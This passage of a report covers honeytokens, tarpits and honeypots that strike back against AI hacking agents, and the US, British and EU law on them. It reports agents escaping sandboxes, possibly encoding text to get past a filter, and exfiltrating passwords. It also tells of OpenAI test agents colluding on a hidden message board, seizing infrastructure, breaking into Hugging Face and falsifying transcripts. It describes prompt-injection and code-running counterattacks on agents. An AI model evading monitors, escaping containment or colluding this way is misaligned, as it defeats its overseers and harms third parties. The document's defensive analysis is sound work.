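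If the harness keeps the whole record, the agent should stay blocked until someone clears it. Companies can use the filter with agents that have valid accounts. Like the spam traps that blocked a sender after one message, it doesn't need anyone to read an alarm before it blocks an agent.

Anthropic tested the idea on recorded Siren sessions. The agent had escaped in 1,294 of 1,753 sessions (74%), and the filter would have blocked a request in 1,209 of those (93%), according to *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes* (Pogorelec, 2026). The newest Claude models reach outside the sandbox far less often in Siren, so the recordings probably came from an older model or a more tempting setup.

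A replay can't show how an agent would react to being blocked, and Anthropic expects some agents to look for a way around the filter. An agent that delegates work to subagents (copies of itself with smaller tasks) might notice that they fail whenever they read a certain file, and have them encode the text so that the filter doesn't recognize it. Anthropic's software therefore includes the detected string in the subagent's error message by default. If the main agent passes that message to its model, the filter blocks the main agent too.

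The filter also acts only after the agent has read the string. An agent that copies a secret file straight to another server, without displaying its contents, could send the data away before any honeytoken enters its record. A company worried about unknown weaknesses has to guess where to place honeytokens, whereas Anthropic knew roughly where an escaped agent would end up because it had built the weaknesses into the sandboxes.

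Even a correct alarm may not mean that an agent is dangerous. In the Siren figures, only about 2% to 8% of the newest models' excursions outside the sandbox ended in misuse. A honeytoken that reacts to being read would mostly stop agents that were just looking around. That is fine if the goal is containment, since the agent shouldn't have been there. A company that wants to know which agents misuse what they find would do better with a fake password that raises an alarm when an agent tries to log in with it.

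Agents with a broad assignment will also cause false alarms. An agent that has to search a whole disk for outdated software may read a honeytoken without doing anything wrong, and a legitimate agent in Ghifiardi's experiment lost its access because of a fake key. Clear rules about what is off limits should keep well-behaved agents away from the bait and make the remaining contacts more suspicious. Neither the replay nor Siren measured how often honeytokens would interrupt agents doing ordinary work.

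The strings also need to be kept secret, because anyone who learned one could block the company's agents by putting it in an email or document they read. The filter affects only the traffic of the company that set the string, and that company can restore service by replacing it.

A canary can also be useful in places agents are allowed to go. During an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a harmful prompt, and Claude sent cloud passwords to an outside address in 24 of 25 tries. Staff then discussed the prompt on Slack before someone remembered that some internal agents read Slack. They added a canary string to the conversation to detect whether anything picked up the prompt. This canary tracks where a dangerous text spreads, and an agent that sets it off may have done nothing wrong.

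### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, used an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

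OpenAI had received warnings before the attack. According to its technical report, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found the message board that agents were using at the time, but advised that the run didn't need to stop. A second alert came on 5 July, after the agents had overloaded Artifactory, the internal store where they were supposed to get software packages. Staff discovered that agents had taken it over, shut it down and removed the shared password. The tests resumed on 7 July.

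Agents reached the internet through Artifactory the next day and broke into Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed an incident on 16 July. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity inside its own network on 19 July and linked it to Hugging Face on 20 July.

Neither of the two early alerts came from a decoy. It is unclear whether either company had decoys elsewhere in its network. Judging from the timeline, a decoy might have raised an alarm at several points. The last two columns of this table are untested inferences.

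| Date | What agents did | Possible decoy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | Gained administrator rights in Artifactory | A fake administrator key stored there | Staff had an alert a day later anyway and let the run continue |
| 9 July | Took control of the virtual machine around a sandbox | A honeytoken among that machine's files | An agent might never open the file |
| 10 July | Found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and checked what they allowed | A fake credential in a similar dataset | Bots and curious strangers would try it too |
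| From 11 July | Took passwords and keys from a Hugging Face server and confirmed that a cloud storage key worked | A fake storage key next to the real ones | The agents were already inside |

The virtual machine looks like the best place for OpenAI to have put a decoy. An agent had no legitimate reason to be there, and an alarm on 9 July would have come two days before the intrusion into Hugging Face's production systems. For Hugging Face, the fake storage key would have been the most reliable decoy, because none of its own programs would ever use it. The agents tested what they found, so the key would probably have triggered an alarm on 11 July, too late to prevent the first intrusion but possibly early enough to limit it.

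Decoys would have had some advantages against this group. The agents posted credentials on the message board for others to use, so a single fake key might have reached hundreds of them. They also researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of those it evaluated. A decoy's log is harder to falsify if it is kept on a separate machine. The agents already warned newcomers away from information that they thought would get them disqualified, and they could have spread a warning about a decoy just as fast, but the first contact would already have set off the alarm.

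Decoys are also hard to use in a security test, because the agents are assigned to find flaws and break in. They would trigger any bait inside the assigned target during normal work, so OpenAI could have learned something only from bait outside the target.

The alert of 27 June was accurate, and people investigated it, but the run continued. A decoy would probably have changed little unless OpenAI had decided in advance to stop the run on any contact. Thinkst's *Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026) notes that deception was one of the few defenses OpenAI recommended in a talk at the Black Hat security conference that August, though Thinkst sells canaries and has an interest in pointing this out. An automatic filter like Anthropic's would have removed the need to decide about each agent, but blocking one agent would still have left more than a thousand others on the message board, so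 the alarm would have had to halt the whole evaluation.

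## Traps that strike back, and the legal and ethical limits

A fake key inside OpenAI's or Hugging Face's network would have stayed on the company's own computers and raised an alarm. Other traps affect the attacker's side, and a few run the defender's code on the attacker's machine. The further a trap reaches beyond the defender's network, the more likely it is to break the law or harm someone who wasn't involved in the attack.

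### How far each practice reaches

A visitor to a passive decoy or tarpit can disconnect at any time. Some defenses go further and use text meant to change an agent's next step. Examples include CHeaT's notice forbidding penetration tests and the request for the agent's instructions in Reworr and Volkov's honeypots.

Defenders can also use a trap to request something that belongs to the attacker. Wang and colleagues' AgentTrap obtained the operator's API key in 9 of 48 runs. The most aggressive traps give the defender control of part of the attacker's machine.

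| Practice | Example | Effect on the attacker's side | Legal risk for a private defender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive decoy | A fake password that raises an alarm | None | Low |
| Delay | LaBrea | A program waits, or its operator pays for more tokens | Usually low |
| Text aimed at the agent | A notice that forbids testing | The agent stops or reveals itself | Low for a request to stop, higher for an order to change files |
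| Collecting credentials | AgentTrap's request for an API key | The agent gives up a secret | Unclear, and high if the defender uses the secret |
| Running code | ArtexPot | The defender controls part of the machine | High |

The last column is a rough reading of US and British law.

### Counterattacks from Mantis to ArtexPot

*Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) describes Mantis, a system that combines decoy services with prompt injection. In passive mode, Mantis keeps an attacking agent busy until the agent runs out of budget. In active mode, it gets the agent to give the defender control of the attacker's machine. Pasquini and colleagues reported that Mantis worked in more than 95% of their tests, but the agents ran on models from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since trained models to resist prompt injection.

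Newer agents have a different weakness. NebuSec, a security company in San Francisco, built seven decoys aimed at ARTEX and published them in November 2026. NebuSec's *ArtexPot* project page calls them "honeypots that hack the hacking agent back". The Hacker News' *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Used by Cybercriminals Can Be Hacked* (2026) reports that NebuSec's code ran inside ARTEX's container (a partly isolated environment on the operator's machine) in 33 of 36 runs against the first six decoys. It ran in all eight runs against the seventh. The fastest success took 27 seconds.

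NebuSec used a fairly strict test of success. *ARTEX Honeypots* (David, 2026) reports that the defenders had to receive a message from the agent's machine and also complete four tasks there with code they had written after the connection opened.

None of these successes relied on prompt injection. NebuSec also planted eight direct instructions to the agent, which downloaded seven of them and followed none. The agent ran NebuSec's code because the code came with material the agent handled as part of an ordinary task. Training a model to ignore stray instructions therefore only partly protects its operator.

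The Danish consultancy Baldur Security independently got its own code to run inside ARTEX and published its findings on the same day. Its evidence is a single documented run with the model GLM-5.3. The agent refused at first because it judged the code unsafe, but ran it later in the same session.

These results don't show how often a counterattack would succeed against real criminals. NebuSec chose the six scenarios, gave its two models different tasks and tested one version of ARTEX with default settings. NebuSec also designed the seventh decoy using lessons from the first 36 runs. Neither team showed that its code could escape the container to the host machine, although the container already held the operator's passwords and keys.

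An operator can also remove much of the weakness by giving every task a disposable sandbox, keeping secrets out of it and restricting its network access, as David recommends. Strix, one of the agents in the AgentTrap tests, already worked in a similar way. Its tools could not reach the API key, so the agent could not have given the key away even if the decoy had fooled its model.

葉 (2026), in *反制AI滲透測試工具 資安團隊推開源蜜罐反駭攻擊者*, reports a concern that publishing ArtexPot will prompt attackers to fix their tools. A NebuSec spokesperson answered that secrecy is not a lasting defense. That is true, but it also means defenders shouldn't expect this counterattack to work for long.

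A counterattack can obtain intelligence that a passive decoy can't, such as the operator's files. *Say Shibboleth* describes BlackSea, a system that was built for this purpose and also runs code on the attacker's machine. The paper calls such methods "not generally applicable" because they can amount to hacking back, or breaking into an attacker's computer in response to an attack. The paper's own traps are usually enough for a company that mainly wants to know which tool attacked it.

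### Whose machine it is

A defender knows the address an attack comes from, but often not who owns the machine. Criminals commonly attack through hijacked computers, so a counterattack may hit an earlier victim. They also rent servers. *Artex AI attack consoles* (Alum, 2026) reports that many of the 1,465 exposed ARTEX consoles Censys found were on rented hosting. In those cases a hosting company owns the hardware, and code that escaped from the attacker's container could affect the company's other customers.

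The agent's operator may not be a criminal. ARTEX's developer released it for authorized security tests, and a code review by Café Security Research found that ARTEX applies its limits on permitted targets to its own records but not to the commands its agents run. An authorized tester's agent could therefore reach a stranger's decoy. If that decoy struck back, the defender might obtain the passwords of the tester's client, which had no part in the mistake.

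Even a small share of such visitors would matter. If 1,000 agents reached a decoy that strikes back successfully 92% of the time, and 3% of them belonged to authorized testers, the defender would break into about 28 testers' systems. A passive decoy would instead raise 30 false alarms, and no tester would lose data.

Credentials have the same problem. Some attackers run their models on stolen API keys, so a key that a trap collects may belong to another victim. If a tarpit runs up a bill on that key, the bill goes to that victim. This is one more reason to prefer traps that use up an agent's time over traps that use up its tokens, at least until the defender knows who is paying.

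### Unauthorized access in the United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and obtain information from it. It also prohibits intentionally causing damage by sending a program, and damage includes making data unavailable. The law has no exception for victims who strike back. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) notes that people who suffer damage or loss from a violation can also sue. A court would likely sympathize with the owner of a hijacked server that was damaged in a counterattack.

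The operator of an attack agent has agreed to run the agent, not the defender's hidden code. This weakens one possible defense of ArtexPot, that it never enters anyone's computer because the agent fetches the material and runs it. People who open an infected email attachment also start the program themselves, and that doesn't excuse whoever sent it. No US court seems to have ruled on a defender who used such a trap, so the argument may be a little stronger than this comparison suggests.

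The Justice Department advises victims not to hack back, partly because many attacks come from compromised systems and the response may damage another victim's computer. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 authorized companies to use defensive measures on their own systems, but excluded measures that give them unauthorized access to somebody else's system or substantially harm it.

A recent ruling bears on who is responsible when software does the hacking. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had kept an AI shopping assistant out of Amazon's store. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes it as the first appeals court decision on AI agents under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The ruling, as quoted in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*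 on Eric Goldman's blog, calls the assistant "a tool, not a person". In the court's view, the customers, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

The case did not involve traps, and its reach is limited. The law firm ZwillGen points out that the court did not rule out holding a developer responsible on other facts, and did not decide whether the access was authorized. Techdirt adds that the hard part is working out which person did the accessing. That should be simple when a criminal uses ARTEX to attack a bank, but much harder when an agent leaves its sandbox during a test. By the same reasoning, a company whose decoy uses a language model to decide when to strike back can't blame the model for the decision.

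### Failed bills and a federal program

Members of Congress have tried to loosen the rule. Representative Tom Graves introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act in 2017 and again in 2019. Companies that notified the FBI first would have had a defense against prosecution for entering an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt the attack. The bill would not have allowed them to destroy other people's data, and injured parties could still have sued them. Neither version became law.

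US policy shifted in 2026. That summer, a Senate committee approved a pilot program for private-sector hacking (Waterman, 2026, *American Hackers-for-Hire Proposal Sparks Heavy Criticism*). On 12 August, President Trump signed a memorandum creating a program that lets selected companies hack foreign criminal groups for the government (White House, 2026, *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime*). The memorandum followed a March strategy that included a promise to "unleash the private sector" (Paul, Weiss, *White House Establishes Program*).

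Cooley describes how the program should work:

1. A company meets technical and security standards and signs a contract with the Justice Department or the Department of Homeland Security.
2. It puts at least $1 million into a bond or escrow account, which it forfeits if it breaks the contract.
3. Officials approve each operation individually. An operation may secretly collect information from a group's computers, or disrupt and even destroy its systems.
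4. If the operation strays, for instance onto a computer that an American controls, the company has to stop, limit the damage and report it.

In *Missed the Marque*, Hardy (2026) notes that journalists quickly called the participants "cyber privateers", after the private ships that governments once licensed to capture enemy vessels. The comparison overstates how much freedom the companies have, because officials must approve each operation.

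A honeypot that strikes back automatically would fit this program badly, because it responds to whoever arrives, before anyone has identified the attacker or approved an operation. Baker McKenzie's *United States President Authorizes Private Sector Cyber Operations Program* (2026) also explains that the targets are foreign groups outside government. These include groups that run phishing and impersonation scams, but not a state's own hackers, and ARTEX's known users include state-backed groups. A participating company might use a trap against a group it had already identified, if officials approved the plan. An ordinary company with a decoy on its network gains no new permission.

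Even participants may face lawsuits. The CFAA exempts authorized activity by law enforcement, but Cooley considers it unclear how far this protects a private company acting for an agency. The memorandum also can't protect a company from foreign hacking laws. Larson (2026) says in *Trump administration wants to allow companies to hack foreign cybercriminals* that the memorandum gives few details. In *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, CSIS thinks the missing details will decide whether the program succeeds.

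### Recording an intruder, and entrapment

A honeypot records what an intruder types, so wiretapping law also applies. The federal Wiretap Act bans intercepting the content of communications, but it lets a private party to a communication record it, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. An intruder who sends commands to a honeypot is communicating with its owner's system, so the owner has a good claim to be a party. Companies that provide communication services may also intercept traffic when necessary to protect their rights or property.

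Since 2001 the Act has also contained an exception for computer trespassers. With the owner's permission, someone acting for the government may intercept a trespasser's communications with that computer as part of an investigation. A company that monitors an intruder on its own initiative can't rely on this exception and needs one of the others.

The legal grounds for recording are weakest when an intruder uses a high-interaction honeypot to talk to someone else, such as an accomplice or a new victim. The owner is not a party to that conversation, and it would be awkward to argue that recording it was necessary to protect a machine meant to let intruders in. Restricting outgoing connections, which defenders already do for safety, also reduces this problem.

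People sometimes object that honeypots are entrapment. In US law, entrapment is a defense for people the government induced to commit a crime they were not already disposed to commit. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction because government agents had spent more than two years persuading the defendant to order illegal material.

The entrapment defense restrains the government because the government could otherwise create crimes and then punish people for them. A private company has no power to prosecute, so an intruder caught in a honeypot that the company runs for its own protection can't claim entrapment. The police may also offer an ordinary opportunity to commit a crime, and a server with a weak password is little more than that. The defense could apply if investigators directed a company's chatbot to spend weeks urging a reluctant person to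 break in. Companies in the new federal program should therefore be more careful, since they act on the government's behalf.

### How a cable-theft law caught a tarpit

LaBrea only delayed its visitors, but it still ran into legal trouble. Liston withdrew it because he was worried about an Illinois criminal statute, as Hulme (2003) reported at the time in *Security Developer Snared In Legal Tar Pit*. TaoSecurity's 2004 account mistakenly attributed the withdrawal to US copyright law, probably because critics called the Illinois law and similar ones in six other states "super-DMCA" laws, after the federal Digital Millennium Copyright Act.

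The Illinois law banned creating a device that could disrupt a communication service without the provider's express authorization. It also banned concealing where a communication came from or was going. LaBrea kept worms' connections open and answered for machines that didn't exist, so it arguably fell under both bans. Princeton CITP's *LaBrea Unavailable Due To Illinois SuperDMCA* suggests that the law's supporters had never heard of such a program and banned it by accident. According to eWeek's *New Law Putting Net—and You—at Risk*, the law's apparent purpose was to stop cable theft.

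Liston took LaBrea off his website on 15 April 2003. The law allowed a five-year prison sentence for having 50 or more illegal devices, and civil damages of up to $10,000 per device. Hulme notes that "device" could include software, so a free program with many users might have led to large damages. An executive of the film industry's trade association, which promoted such laws, replied that the laws were about theft and that nobody would go to jail for using a firewall.

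Hulme reports no prosecution or threat against Liston, so the episode doesn't show that LaBrea was illegal. Liston gave the program away and thought it was wrong that he should have to pay a lawyer to find out whether doing so was legal. A vague law can therefore discourage a harmless defense even if no court has ruled on it, especially when volunteers build the defense.

### Britain and the European Union

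In Britain, section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offense to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to access a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorized. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Section 3 covers unauthorized acts that impair a computer, whether intentionally or recklessly, and carries a maximum sentence of ten years.

The phrase "cause a computer to perform any function" in Britain's Computer Misuse Act fits a trap at least as well as the CFAA's "access". A defender who tricks an agent into running code causes the attacker's computer to do something, even though the agent takes the last step. The Act applies to a defender in Britain even if the server is abroad. Section 3A also covers supplying a tool that the supplier believes is likely to be used in such offenses, so it could apply to someone in Britain who publishes a counterattack.

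The Act has no general exception for self-defense. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was considering a legal defense for researchers who find and report flaws, but that proposal doesn't imply any permission to attack an attacker.

European data protection law affects even passive decoys, because their logs contain internet addresses. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that such an address can be personal data for a website's operator if the operator has legal means to identify the person behind it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) still allows a company to process addresses where this is necessary and proportionate for network security. The company should have a reason for collecting the data, protect it, and delete it when it is no longer needed.

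A honeypot's owner can therefore usually keep a log for security. Publishing a list of addresses as "attackers" is riskier, since an address may belong to the owner of a hijacked computer. The GDPR's stricter rules for data about criminal offenses could also apply to such a list. Decoy victims also collect voices, photographs and bank details, some of which belong to people whose identities scammers have stolen.

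Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, requires providers to design any AI system that talks directly to people so that those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious. A decoy victim that followed this rule would be useless because it would reveal itself to the scammer. The Act exempts systems that the law authorizes for detecting, preventing or investigating crime. Police could more easily rely on that exemption than a private scambaiting company, which would need a law that authorizes its work.

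California's bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, is narrower. It bans using an undisclosed bot to mislead people online in order to promote a sale or influence a vote. A decoy that pretends to be interested in a fake investment does neither, so the law probably doesn't apply.

### The law in three practical cases

When a company leaves a honeytoken, such as a fake cloud password, on a server and an attack agent tries to log in with it, the company records the attempt on a system that it or its supplier runs. US, British and EU law all generally allow this, and the company hasn't touched anyone else's computer. The canaries that caught ARTEX in Tracebit's 59 test attacks were passive in this way. A company that puts honeytokens around its own AI agents faces even less legal risk, because it controls both the agents and the honeytokens.

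The legal answer changes if the bait acts after the attacker takes it. Some fake documents contact the defender when someone opens them, which reveals that computer's address. A document that merely loads a picture from the defender's website is probably low-risk, since ordinary documents do that too. One that searches the computer and sends back a list of its files is much closer to unauthorized access. The Graves bill would have exempted programs that only report an attacker's location and identity, which suggests its supporters did not consider them clearly legal already.

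Under federal US law, a company whose bot talks to a scam caller can probably record the call as a party to it. Some states, including California and Illinois, generally require everyone's consent to record a private conversation. The simplest precaution is to announce that the call may be recorded. Many businesses do this, so the announcement needn't reveal the bot.

In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that federal limits on robocalls cover AI-generated voices. A bot that only answers calls isn't making a robocall, but one that phones suspected scammers might be. In the EU, the bot's operator would also have to deal with the disclosure rule and justify keeping the recording.

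A phone company that diverts calls to a bot has a harder legal case to make than someone who answers their own phone, because the caller dialed a customer and perhaps neither of them agreed to the diversion. Some callers may also be innocent, as in the TPG pilot. Getting the customer's permission in advance and deleting recordings of misdirected calls would reduce the legal risk.

When AgentTrap requests an API key, the agent finds one on its operator's machine and sends it. The defender never logs in to that machine, so this may not count as access under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. British law seems less favorable to the defender, who has deliberately caused the attacker's computer to retrieve and send secret data. No case in either country seems to have settled the question.

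Using the key would make matters much worse, because the defender would be logging in to a model company's service with somebody else's credential, and the bill might go to another victim. It would be safer to store the key securely without testing it and report it to the company that issued it. That company can lawfully check its own records, cancel the key and contact the account's owner. Running code on the attacker's machine to copy the key adds an intrusion on that machine, which is hard to defend under either law.

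NebuSec warns that unauthorized hacking back is illegal in many countries. According to David, the company designed its public honeypot to collect only basic information and then disconnect. That limits the harm, but if the honeypot collects the information by running code on a visitor's machine, even brief access can be unauthorized.

### Ethical objections and replies

Traps can harm people who trigger them by mistake. Ordinary security tools also block innocent customers, so a small number of errors isn't a reason to reject decoys altogether. But a blocked customer knows that something is wrong and can complain, while someone talking to a bot or placing orders in a copied application may not realize it. Defenders who deceive suspected attackers therefore have a greater duty to look for mistakes than those who block them.

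Defenders can meet that duty without ruining the deception. A phone company could message its customer after each diverted call, so that the customer could call back a friend or a doctor without alerting a scammer. If a router moves suspects to a copy, staff could review any client that later pays or contacts customer service. A defender can't undo a counterattack that has exposed a tester's client passwords, which is a moral reason to automate only responses that can be undone.

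Scambaiting raises a different problem because many scam workers are victims too. A bot that wastes a trafficked worker's day may get that worker punished while the bosses lose very little.

Defenders of scambaiting can reply that the people being robbed are also victims, and that their money pays for the compounds. That is a good reason to disrupt the business, but not to waste as much of a worker's time as possible. In an email scam, a decoy that gets an account number and then stops replying can help a bank after the worker has sent only a few messages. Nobody has measured whether bosses also punish workers for lost accounts, so even this approach may do some harm.

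Hacking a compound's computers to destroy its systems would stop some fraud for a while, but it could also erase lists of workers, debts and victims that might help police rescue people or return money. Operations under the new federal program should therefore try to copy such records before they disrupt anything.

If an attacker takes over a high-interaction honeypot and uses it against others, the owner bears more responsibility than someone whose server has an unknown flaw, because the owner deliberately put a weak machine on the internet. The owner has to restrict outgoing traffic to protect strangers, even though this can reveal the honeypot. An owner who can't monitor the machine should choose a low-interaction honeypot.

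An attacker could also trick a defender into breaking into an innocent company by sending that company's agent to a trap that strikes back. Criminals can learn from published counterattacks how to take over legitimate testing agents. NebuSec's argument against secrecy has some force, since testers can't protect themselves from a weakness they don't know about. Publishing only after the makers of affected tools have had time to repair them would keep most of this benefit.

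Researchers who study attackers rarely ask for consent, because a scammer who knew about the study would leave or behave differently. US rules for federally funded research on people allow an ethics board to waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would otherwise be impracticable and the waiver doesn't harm the participants' rights or welfare. Researchers can easily argue that a honeypot that counts login attempts poses minimal risk, but this is harder to argue for weeks of conversation with a scammer who may be held captive.

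The waiver also depends on what happens to the data. Researchers can limit what they ask for and remove names and details that might identify a worker to a boss. Giving bank account details to a bank has a clear protective purpose, but publishing a full conversation may not. Review boards usually expect researchers to tell participants about the deception afterwards when appropriate. Telling a worker in a scam gang might put them in danger, so researchers may have good reason not to.

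The main argument for deception is that refusing to use it also leaves people exposed. A bank that learns a scammer's account number from a decoy can protect its customers, and a hospital that detects an intruder through a fake password can act before patient records are stolen. A second argument is that people who break into a system have little claim to honest answers from it.

This argument justifies a particular trap only to the extent that the trap prevents harm and a more honest measure wouldn't do as well. A honeytoken is easy to justify because it takes little effort to set up and misleads almost nobody except intruders. A bot that collects accounts can be justified if banks act on the information. Wasting scammers' time for its own sake is harder to justify, and counterattacks are hardest, because nobody has shown that they protect a target better than blocking the attacker and reporting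 what the defender has already recorded.
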